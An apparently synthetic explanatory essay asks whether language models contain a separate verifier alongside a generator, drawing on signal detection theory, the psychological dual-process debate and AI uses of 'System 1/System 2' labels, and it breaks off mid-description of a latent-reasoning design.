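# Is the split between generating and verifying a real structure in language models?

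## What the question means and how it could be answered

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. A user can ask it about the same fact in two ways. "What is the capital of France?" asks the model to generate an answer, which means producing one when the question supplies none. "Is Paris the capital of France?" asks it to verify an answer, which means judging whether the one supplied is correct.

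Language models are often better at verifying answers than at generating them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's since-superseded GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It got 50% of them right, give or take seven points. When they showed it a final score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. The difference between a model's accuracy at verifying and at generating answers to the same questions is called the generation-verification gap, and here it is 34 points.

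Engineers already exploit the gap between generating and verifying. They sample N answers and keep the one that a verifier scores highest (best-of-N), or they have a model judge its own answer (self-evaluation). Many writers go further and describe the model as a generator plus a verifier, often in terms taken from psychology's dual-process theories, which divide human thinking into two kinds. A gap alone doesn't show whether that description predicts anything that a simpler one wouldn't.

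The size of a gap also depends on the scoring method. If only one in ten of the proposed answers is wrong, a model that accepts everything scores 90%, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a model could get by always giving the more likely verdict. The choice of wrong answers also matters, because a model will reject "Banana" as the French capital far more readily than it will reject "London". *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is right, minus the share for which the verifier selects a right one. A large gap in that sense indicates a poor verifier, which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning.

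"Verification is easier than generation" can mean three things. The first, about tasks, is that for some problems checking a solution takes less work than finding one, whoever does the work. The second, about performance, is that a particular model is right more often when it checks answers than when it produces them. The third, about mechanism, is that the model contains a distinct part that does the checking. The basketball figures establish the claim about performance for one model and one kind of fact, but they are not evidence for or against the other two claims. The claim about tasks also doesn't imply the claim about mechanism. A person with a pocket calculator can confirm the factors of a large number far faster than they can find them, even though the calculator has no distinct part for checking.

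### What researchers can see inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, small networks process each token's list separately, and the layer adds the results to the lists. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

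The model processes both questions about France through the same layers, with the same learned weights. After "Is Paris the capital of France?", the relevant scores are those for YES and NO. The difference between them, called the logit margin, measures how strongly the model favors one answer before it produces a word. The design doesn't include a separate verifier, so if one exists, training has formed it inside layers that also produce answers.

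To look for such a part, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. If true and false statements separate along one direction in the space of activations, that direction is called a truth direction. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high AUC shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

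To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on the model's internals. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?", copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the verdict changes. Ablation is a cruder method in which they switch a component off and see what the model can no longer do. With enough of these experiments, they can sometimes isolate a circuit, a small set of components and connections that causally accounts for a behaviour. A distinct verifier should appear as a circuit that matters for verdicts but has little effect on answers.

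### Whether checking is easier than finding

People who believe that checking is easier in general usually have P versus NP in mind. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* gives the example of prime factors, which are hard to find for a big number but easy to check by multiplying. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, imagines looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a given list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

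Most researchers, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. A more specific belief about how hard it is to find solutions has turned out to be wrong. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but far too slow to make every problem in NP easy to solve. Proofs in November showed that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different, but according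 to Quanta Magazine they don't settle whether P and NP differ either.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier than generating in general. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the proof would show only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. Outside NP, generating can be easier than checking. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints a word, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

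Defenders of the slogan can reasonably reply that this example compares one easy instance of generating with every instance of verifying. The one-line program is as easy to check as it was to write. Someone who asks for a halting program can reject any submission that doesn't obviously halt, and ask for a simpler program or a proof. That is closer to what complexity theorists mean by checking, where a solution comes with evidence for it. Checking in this sense need never be harder than finding, since a checker who has a method for finding solutions can ignore the evidence and run the method.

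The reply works less well against an opponent. Refusing doubtful submissions helps only if the checker can tell which ones are doubtful, and a program with a deliberately hidden security flaw looks fine. It is usually easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, but confirming that there are none means ruling out every attack. Checking can also be hard without an opponent. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a quick way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, though whoever multiplied them could supply the factors. So much of the disagreement is about what the checker receives along with the answer and who chose the case.

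"Is Paris the capital of France?" falls outside this whole argument. The word "Paris" arrives with no working to inspect, and a model that cannot look anything up can check it only by drawing on the same fact that would have produced it. Davidson and colleagues accordingly separate three kinds of gap:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it. Researchers can measure both abilities objectively and trace both to particular training data.
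- A computational gap arises where finding takes a search and checking doesn't, as with prime factors. Results are still easy to mark, but the underlying skill draws on a large, scattered set of training examples.
- An aesthetic gap is the one familiar to anybody who admires Shakespeare and can't write like him. Language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. Here there is no objective mark to measure against.

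An explanation of one kind of gap may not apply to the others. For factual gaps, Davidson and colleagues point out that a model giving a verdict usually chooses between two words, while a model giving an answer chooses from its whole vocabulary, often several times in a row, and can make an error each time. This difference nearly explains the factual gap without assuming that the model contains a verifier.

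### How one score can produce a gap

Under the single-score model, a language model computes one score for how well a candidate answer fits a question. It generates by giving the candidate with the highest score, and verifies by accepting a proposed answer if its score is above a threshold. This is the natural null hypothesis because it involves no checking that isn't also part of answering.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, quantifies this. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's two quantities and applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average scores of true and false cases, in units of the scores' spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. For example, if both sets of scores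 follow bell curves of the same width with d′ = 2, a threshold exactly halfway between the averages gives c = 0.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for a yes/no judgement, which it applies to people judging whether they have seen an item before. The chance of accepting a true case is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, this is Φ(1), or about 84%. By symmetry, the model also rejects about 84% of false cases.

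Generating is a harder contest, because the true answer has to outscore every rival at once. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the formula for picking the highest of m candidates:

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For each score x that the true answer might get, the formula multiplies the likelihood of that score by the chance that all m − 1 rivals fall below it, and adds up the results. With d′ = 2 and 100 candidates, p is about 32%. The true answer would beat any one rival 92% of the time, but with 99 rivals there are 99 chances for a false answer to score unusually high.

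| Number of candidates | Generates the true answer | Judges one answer correctly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 84% | −8 |
| 3 | 87% | 84% | −3 |
| 4 | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| 10 | 67% | 84% | +17 |
| 100 | 32% | 84% | +52 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 84% | +72 |

The same score, equally informative in every row, produces a large, small or reversed gap depending on how many candidates compete, so none of these gaps requires a second process.

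The basketball figures fit this picture rather well. Accepting 80% of true final scores and rejecting 88% of false ones implies a d′ of about 2.0, with a slightly strict threshold. A single score of that quality would generate the right result half the time if there were about thirty plausible final scores. The fit may be a coincidence, because nobody has counted the plausible final scores. The single-score model can fit almost any single gap if that number can be chosen freely, which is a weakness of the model as an explanation.

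Its closest published relative is a theorem about errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that generating a valid output implicitly involves answering "Is this valid?" about each candidate. Their score is the probability that the language model gives to a piece of text, and their classifier calls the text valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

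error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after the initial phase of training. When both corrections are small, a classifier that misjudges 10% of an even mix of valid and invalid texts implies a model that generates errors at least about 20% of the time. One set of probabilities is enough for the asymmetry. But in this theorem the mathematician applies the threshold from outside. It doesn't follow that a model consults the same probabilities when a user types a yes/no question.

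*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared generating and verifying directly. For many candidate answers, such as "mammal", it measured how strongly a model favoured the candidate as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" and how strongly the model favoured "Yes" in reply to "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" If one score served both prompts, the two measurements should rise and fall together. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, their correlation was 0.76 for categories like this one and 0.58 for synonyms, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of the 0.76 arises only because both prompts separate true pairs from false ones. The correlation was 0.55 among true pairs alone and 0.45 among false pairs alone.

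That is evidence against a strict single-score model, though the most striking individual cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Gemma accepted that poodles are mammals but was comparatively unlikely to continue the sentence with "mammal". A single score could produce this result if "mammal" scored above the threshold for acceptance but below another candidate, presumably "dog". Gemma also answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of". This too is consistent with a single score, because the best available candidate can still fall below the threshold. The single-score model rules out a narrower pattern, in which a language model prefers one candidate to another as an answer to a question but is more likely to accept the other when shown both in turn. A correlation pooled over many questions combines such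 reversals with harmless effects, such as how common a word is, so it cannot show how far off the strict model is.

### Four tests

The two-part description has to do better than this null hypothesis. Four tests bear on whether it does.

1. Does the result exceed what the single-score model predicts? A raw gap doesn't, for the reasons above. A result would count if the gap stayed large when few candidates were in play, or if a model's verdicts ranked the candidates for a question differently from its answers.

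2. Can each ability change without the other? Psychologists call a change that affects one ability and spares the other a dissociation. Some dissociations are cheap. Training a model to say "yes" more readily moves its threshold, which alters its verdicts and leaves its answers alone, and the single-score model allows that. It also allows a new crop of tempting wrong answers to hurt generating and spare verifying. Better evidence would be a change in how well verdicts separate true from false while answers stay as they were. Best of all is a double dissociation, in which one intervention damages only verifying and another damages only generating, provided that neither works merely by moving the threshold or adding rivals.

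3. Does the same verifier serve different tasks? Talk of "the verifier" suggests one faculty that checks sums, facts and grammar alike. Researchers could instead find a separate checking mechanism for each task. Such a finding would still refute the single-score model for those tasks, but "verifier" would then be a name for a collection of unrelated mechanisms, and knowing how one of them worked would say little about the next.

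4. Did the two-part description predict a result before anyone saw it? This is the hardest test to pass, because the description is so easy to apply afterwards. If a model catches its own mistake, its verifier worked; if it misses the mistake, its verifier was weak or never engaged. A description that can absorb both outcomes has to say in advance which one to expect, and under what conditions.

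## The dispute over two kinds of thinking in psychology

Psychologists have disagreed for about fifty years over whether human thinking comes in two kinds. Dual-process theories hold that it does, but there are many of them (Keith Stanovich had listed 23 by 2004), and an argument that refutes one may not apply to another. It therefore helps to start with one careful version, which Evans and Stanovich set out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They were replying to critics of dual-process theories in general, and they conceded a good deal.

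The usual illustration is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of "10 cents", and many give it as their answer. That is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

### Default answers and interventions

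On Evans and Stanovich's account, someone who meets this problem goes through up to four steps.

1. The wording triggers Type 1 processes, which supply "10 cents" as a default answer.
2. The answer comes with a feeling of rightness, strong or weak. People who feel confident usually stop here.
3. Type 2 processing may intervene. Whether it does depends on that feeling, on how much the answer matters, and on how inclined the person is to check intuitions before accepting them.
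4. An intervention has to hold back the default and also work out something better. Someone may well suspect that 10 cents is wrong and still not find 5 cents.

In "default-interventionist" theories, a fast intuitive answer comes first and slower thinking may then correct it. Bago and De Neys (2017) call this order the framework's standard assumption. Steven Sloman proposed a rival arrangement in which both kinds of processing run at the same time and the person settles any conflict afterwards. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one every time. They also think working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, is too limited to use on every question.

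They also use working memory to define the two types, since Type 2 processing needs it and Type 1 processing doesn't. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever their trigger appears, whether or not the person wants them to. Type 2 processing allows what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which is keeping a supposition ("say the ball costs 10 cents") separate from one's beliefs.

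The other features usually listed for the two types are typical but not essential. Type 1 processing tends to be fast, unconscious and associative, while Type 2 processing tends to be slow, conscious and rule-based. Either type can produce right or wrong answers. A rule that someone has practised for years can run autonomously and give the correct result, and people can reason their way into a bias. Type 1 covers emotional reactions, innate mechanisms and overlearned habits rather than a single system, which is partly why both psychologists stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2.

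Among theories of reasoning this one comes closest to a generator and a verifier (memory research has its own candidates, the generate-recognize theories). One process proposes an answer and another sometimes blocks it. But the line between Type 1 and Type 2 runs across the line between generating and verifying, as simple cases show:

| | Generating | Verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "2 + 2" brings "4" to mind | "2 + 2 = 5" looks wrong at once |
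| Type 2 | Solving an equation for the price of the ball | Adding up the prices to test "10 cents" |

Type 1 and Type 2 processing each produce answers and evaluate them. So even conclusive evidence for Evans and Stanovich's distinction would not show that people generate with one mechanism and verify with another.

### Objections and replies

Osman (2004) and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue that a single system explains the data. Osman argues that people reason with mental representations that vary by degree, and that what look like separate kinds of reasoning come from different parts of that range. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer hold that intuitive and deliberate judgements both work by applying rules. One of their examples is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

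Evans, Barston and Pollard measured this bias in 1983 by asking people whether conclusions followed necessarily from their premises. Told that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are, 71% accepted that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which doesn't follow. Over three experiments, people accepted the four kinds of argument at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
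|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer attribute these figures to a conflict between rules rather than to two processes. Evans and Stanovich, who defend the dual-process view, consider it irrelevant that both kinds of judgement follow rules, because any process that a computer can model follows rules of some sort. They concede that the acceptance rates alone show only that both belief and logic influence people's verdicts. Their evidence for two processes is that people rely more on belief and less on logic when they are under time pressure or holding something else in memory. If these handicaps only made the task harder, they argue, people would guess more and both influences would shrink.

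A defender of the one-system view can answer that the system uses easy rules when it lacks the resources for harder ones. Evans and Stanovich anticipate this answer and find it implausible. They cite brain imaging that shows different areas active when people follow logic than when they follow belief, and the finding that more able people resist belief bias only if researchers tell them to reason logically. I doubt that either finding settles the question, because a single system could use different areas for different rules, and following an instruction takes effort under any theory. A theory in which a single system needs working memory for its harder rules is almost the same as Evans and Stanovich's.

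In all of these belief-bias experiments, participants also judge a conclusion that someone else supplies. If two processes are at work, both are ways of verifying, so the experiments provide no evidence about how verifying relates to generating.

Keren and Schul (2009) complain of unclear concepts, questionable methods and too little evidence. Evans and Stanovich accept much of the criticism of the concepts. Neither now defines the two types of thinking by words like "conscious" and "automatic", which are hard to make precise. Other critics argue that thinking varies by degrees, from casual to careful. Evans and Stanovich reply that this variation occurs within Type 2 processing, because a person working through an equation uses working memory whether or not they do it carefully.

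Keren and Schul also doubt that the features in the two-column lists occur together as consistently as the lists suggest. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer share this doubt, pointing out that six two-way features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, only two of which would occur under a strict two-system theory. Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist ever claimed the features align perfectly, and that one feature that reliably separates the two types is enough to support the distinction.

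Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) deny that the features of the two kinds of thinking align even loosely. They argue that nobody has shown that whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable go together, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. For instance, a practised typist types intentionally but with hardly any effort, so typing has a feature of each kind of thinking. Pennycook and colleagues (2018), a group that includes Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and Thompson, replied that the theory never needed the features to go together and that current theorists reject the view that Melnikoff and Bargh criticise.

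In a rejoinder, Melnikoff and Bargh quoted recent work by four of the five, all but Thompson, that describes Type 1 processing as fast, effortless or unconscious. The quotations are less damaging than they look, because Evans and Stanovich had said only that these features needn't always go together, and still expected that they often would. But that expectation is an empirical claim, and instead of giving evidence for it, Pennycook and colleagues argued that the theory doesn't need it.

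### State-trace analysis

In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) apply a stricter test to the experiments that Evans and Stanovich rely on. They argue that the usual reasoning treats percentages as if they measured a mental quantity in equal steps. If every argument has a single strength, and the chance of accepting it follows the bell curve of signal detection theory, then raising the strength from 0 to 1 raises acceptance from 50% to 84%, a gain of 34 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 14 points, because acceptance is approaching its 100% limit. Someone who looks only at the percentages may infer a second process from the difference between these gains, although the strength rose by the same amount each time.

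State-trace analysis avoids the mistake by relying only on the order of acceptance rates. The researcher chooses two conditions, such as judging with and without a deadline, and plots each kind of argument as a point. Its horizontal position is how often people accept it without a deadline, and its vertical position is how often they accept it with one. If verdicts in both conditions depend on a single strength, people accept a stronger argument at least as often as a weaker one in either condition, so the points lie on one curve, which can have any shape as long as it never turns downward. One variable is not enough to explain the verdicts if people reliably accept one argument more often than another when they have time but less often when they hurry.

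Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that a deadline reduced the effect of validity and increased the effect of belief, which looks like a classic dissociation. On a state-trace plot, however, their four kinds of argument fall very close to a single rising curve.

Stephens and colleagues applied this test to 16 datasets from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich cite. The test depends on how much individual answers varied, which most of the papers didn't report, so the researchers tried three values for the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. With a value of 0.10, six of the 16 datasets required more than one variable. With 0.20 or 0.30, none did. Comparable experiments have average standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25, so using 0.10 favours the dual-process side.

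The analysis shows that most of this evidence, which Evans and Stanovich offered as the strong kind, is compatible with a single variable. It is far from showing that people have only one reasoning process, because a second process is hard to detect in a plot with four points, and two processes could easily leave the points in the same order. The method can also suggest more than one process where there is only one. Yeates and colleagues, in *State-Trace Analysis*, simulated a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that learns sequences. Changing its learning rate was enough to put the points on more than one curve, although psychologists usually count such a network as a single system.

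Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, ran a more demanding test, comparing many one-process and two-process models directly. They used experiments in which people judged whether an argument's conclusion must be true (deduction) or is probable (induction). Across three sets of data, they ruled out every model with two dimensions. The only testable model left had one dimension of argument strength and a separate threshold for each kind of judgement. This is close to a human version of the single-score model, but it covers only these two kinds of judgement, and people might still generate answers by some other means.

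### First answers and second thoughts

Time pressure shows how a group reasons in a hurry, but not whether a particular person who ends up right started out wrong. To test that, psychologists use a two-response design, as Valerie Thompson and colleagues did in 2011. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then take as long as they like and answer again. In Thompson's studies, participants also rated how right their first answer felt.

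That feeling of rightness is the closest thing to an internal check in this literature. Evans and Stanovich report that people who feel confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. So the feeling helps determine whether people check an answer, but it may not indicate whether the answer is right.

It also fits a single score rather well. If an answer feels more right the more strongly it comes to mind, then the strength that produced the answer also determines whether the person questions it. It would be better evidence for a separate verifier if, among answers that came to mind equally strongly, correct ones felt more right than incorrect ones.

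Bago and De Neys, in *Fast logic?*, used the two-response design to test the default-interventionist account. In four experiments, they tried to prevent deliberation before the first answer, using measures such as a tight deadline and a second task to occupy working memory. Correct final answers followed a correct first answer more often than they followed an incorrect one. If sound reasoning depended on correcting a faulty intuition, most people who finished with the right answer would have started with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2019) found the same pattern for the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1*, which reports seven studies of that problem.

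The results fit poorly with the idea that slow thinking corrects fast guesses. Correct final answers to such problems are infrequent, and more than half of them were already correct before people had time to reconsider, so unlimited time helped few of the people who started out wrong. A sceptic can object that a deadline doesn't rule out all deliberation. Some people can do the algebra in seconds, and others have seen the puzzle before.

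Similarly, the correlation between cognitive ability and correct answers, which Evans and Stanovich treat as a sign of Type 2 processing, may come at least partly from better intuitions. Thompson and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge problems by logic or statistics while ignoring their beliefs, or by their beliefs while ignoring logic and statistics. When the two conflicted, the most able people were better at following logic than belief, even against a deadline, while the least able showed the opposite pattern.

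People tend to judge that a logically valid argument is printed in brighter type than an invalid one. Some psychologists take this as evidence of intuitive logic, meaning that people sense validity without trying to. In *Always look on the bright side of logic?*, Hayes, Stephens and colleagues propose instead that people look for a real difference in brightness and fall back on other cues, such as validity, when they can't find one. As this account predicts, the effect disappeared when the difference in brightness was easy to see.

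### De Neys's critique and his revised model

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) draws on results like these to make a general criticism of exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers. For example, people may be asked to choose one of two trays to draw a marble from, winning a prize if the marble is red. One tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the other holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray offers better odds (10% against 9%), but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, people can compare the numbers of red marbles intuitively but have to deliberate to compare the ratios.

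De Neys finds the same assumption in theories of moral judgement, where weighing consequences supposedly takes deliberation, and in theories of cooperation. Early studies seemed to support this assumption, because people who gave the supposedly deliberate answer took longer and scored higher on tests of ability. Later, larger studies have often found no effect or a tiny one. In a meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation, limiting people's deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of cooperative choices by only 3.1% on average.

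Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to start deliberating. If intuition leads a person only to the large tray, it gives no sign that the ratios favor the other one. The person would have to deliberate to discover the conflict that was supposed to prompt the deliberation. Running both kinds of processing all the time would solve the problem, but it would give up the saving in mental effort that the theory was meant to explain.

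In De Neys's revised model, a problem can prompt several intuitions at once, including logically correct ones, which vary in strength. When one is much stronger than the rest, the person feels little uncertainty and gives that answer. When the leading intuitions are about equally strong, uncertainty rises, and once it passes a threshold the person deliberates. Deliberation can strengthen one of the candidates or produce a new one, and it stops when uncertainty falls below the threshold. Someone well practiced at comparing ratios might choose the small tray immediately, while someone with less practice might hesitate and then work it out.

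Before deliberation begins, the monitor in this model only compares the strengths of answers that intuition has already generated, so nothing has to judge whether an answer is correct. De Neys describes the whole argument as "completely orthogonal" to whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, so the model can't count as evidence for two kinds of thinking.

The journal printed 34 commentaries alongside the article. Some commentators argued that automatic reactions to threats show exclusivity, others that theorists had already abandoned it, and others that "switching" is just ordinary branching driven by reward. *The distinction between long-term knowledge and short-term control processes is valid* (2023) defends the old division by redefining it as one between knowledge stored in long-term memory and control exerted in short-term memory. That may well be the most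 defensible version, but it makes the theory less like a split between generating and verifying, because producing an answer and checking one both draw on stored knowledge and can both need control.

### Predictions and relabelling

In their rejoinder, Melnikoff and Bargh argue more generally against the defence that one defining feature is enough. They say that if this feature need not go along with speed, effort, awareness, error or anything else, the theory can't make a single prediction. That is slightly overstated. The claim that Type 2 processing needs working memory is causal, and it implies that filling someone's working memory will hinder this processing. But to test that, a researcher must know which answers come from Type 2 processing before seeing which ones the memory load disrupts.

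Evans and Stanovich hold that correct answers to problems like the bat-and-ball generally require effortful, hypothetical thinking, so people should rarely answer correctly under a deadline and a memory load. Bago and De Neys then found many correct answers under those conditions. Defenders of the theory can class these answers as practised Type 1 responses, and for some people that is probably true. But if they class every correct first answer this way, no first answer can count against the theory, and it loses its testable prediction that such answers will be rare.

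Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared the definitions of many paired terms for two kinds of thinking, from Kant through Freud to Kahneman. Using both a machine-learning model and their own analysis, they concluded that the terms describe much the same thing. Their evidence is about what psychologists write, so it can't show that people think in two ways. But it suggests that having many dual-process theories is poor support for any one of them, since many may restate the same contrast.

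De Neys's model runs a similar risk. If the only evidence that an intuition was strong is that the person gave it as an answer, calling it strong just redescribes the answer. The model becomes testable once researchers estimate the strengths of intuitions independently, for example from how much practice people have had, and use those estimates to predict who will hesitate.

Suppose one person solves the bat-and-ball problem in two seconds and another takes a minute. Calling the quick answer intuitive and the slow one deliberate adds nothing if the labels are based only on the time taken. A dual-process theorist could go further by predicting that holding a string of digits in memory will stop the slow solver but not affect the quick one. Even that result might have a simpler explanation, which is that the quick solver is better at algebra and has more mental capacity to spare.

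## Fast and slow thinking as a description of language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem as most people. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, changed the total price to see whether the error persisted. With totals of $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, GPT-3 answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, but the correct answers are 10, 15 and 35 cents. It was apparently subtracting a dollar each time. Errors like this encouraged researchers to describe language models as having a System 1 and no System 2.

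### How the labels came into AI

AI researchers were already using the labels for other programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a program for the board game Hex. Its System 1 is a neural network that picks moves without looking ahead, and its System 2 is a search through possible continuations. The network learns to imitate the better moves that the search finds, and then guides the next search. The comparison motivated a training method, but it didn't assign generating to one part and judging to the other, because the fast network could both suggest moves and estimate how good a position was.

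Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used the labels to set an agenda for the field. His lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* says that deep learning had succeeded mostly at tasks people do intuitively, and presents reasoning and planning as the next goal. A slide from *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (2019), a talk he gave the same week, equates System 1 with "Current DL" and System 2 with "Future DL". *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) likewise based a research programme on Daniel Kahneman's popular account of the two systems.

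Nye and colleagues wanted to stop GPT-3 from contradicting itself without retraining it. They had it write short stories one sentence at a time. A second component translated each sentence into a command such as drop(Mary, apple) and compared it with a record of where everyone was and what they were holding. If Daniel had the apple, the component rejected the sentence and GPT-3 tried again. Over 50 stories, the component rejected 53.1% of the sentences. Nye and colleagues described GPT-3's sentences as proposals from System 1, the fast system that generates, and called the component that filtered them System 2, the slow system that verifies.

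One of their own tests doesn't fit that scheme. GPT-3 alone correctly answered 29% of 200 questions about such stories. Having another neural network choose among ten GPT-3 answers raised this only to 32.5%. The version with the record of people and objects got all 200 right, but in that version GPT-3 only translated the story and the question into commands. The record, which was supposed to verify answers, generated them.

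Later work applied the labels according to how much a model writes before it answers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and argued that they can also do something resembling System 2 reasoning. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) classes ordinary language models as System 1 and reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, as System 2. Training can also move a task from System 2 to System 1. *System1-Arena* (2026) recounts that Yu and colleagues (2024) used the results of long reasoning to train models that answer directly.

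Companies have since turned the label into a product category. "System One" models such as TypeSafe's Jev take a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls GPT-4 and similar models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. So an ordinary chatbot that answers at once belongs to System 1 in the survey and to System 2 in Roitman's guide. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares two models with the same underlying weights and classifies one as System 1 because it returns probabilities and the other as System 2 because it writes text.

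Roitman calls the terms a "conceptual analogy" for how a program computes. Read that way, the two classifications don't contradict each other, but neither describes parts inside a model.

### Two distinctions and four cases

Fast and slow differ in how much a model writes before it commits itself, whether it is generating or verifying. As with Type 1 and Type 2 thinking in people, all four combinations occur:

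| | Generating | Verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Replying "Paris" when asked for the capital of France | Replying "Yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France |
| Slow | Trying out sums with 19, 36, 55 and 7 until one of them makes 65 | Going through a proposed proof line by line before accepting it |

Written reasoning can help a language model both solve problems and check solutions. The model runs once for every token and can read what it has already written, so in either task, 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow far more computation than a one-word reply.

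*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them fast ones that choose from a list of options. On the hardest checks of whether a recorded task had reached its goal, the fast model GLiDE scored 100%, the same as GPT-6 Luna, which reasons before answering. On the hardest maths problems, GLiDE scored 30% and Luna 97%. Both tests involved judging answers the models had been shown, because the maths problems also came with lists of possible answers, so the results don't show that fast models can verify but not generate. The two tests more likely differ in the number of steps they require. StartLux Auto, which can run with or without reasoning, went from 50.8% to 92.5% in maths when it reasoned.

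Fast verdicts aren't always good either. Clef-27B, another fast model, scored 15% on the completion checks where GLiDE scored 100%. Every score on those checks is a multiple of 5%, so there may be as few as 20 checks.

Pairing a fast generator with a slow verifier therefore covers only two of the four cases, and comparing those two changes both the speed and the task. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests models on reasoning about other people's minds, suggests combining "a System 1 proposer with a System 2 verifier". If this combination beat a fast model working alone, the reason could be the check or the extra computation. A fairer comparison would be with a single model that spends the same number of tokens reasoning towards its answer.

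### Two modules against one network

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, made a comparison of this kind. They studied latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of words. Their starting point was a design by Liu and colleagues (2024) with two networks: a Base that predicts text, which they cast as System 1, and a Coprocessor, which they cast as System 2. It works in three steps:

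1. The Base reads the text and stores its activations.
2. The Coprocessor reads those activations together with a fixed number of trainable placeholders. It turns each placeholder into a "latent", a list of numbers that serves as a message.
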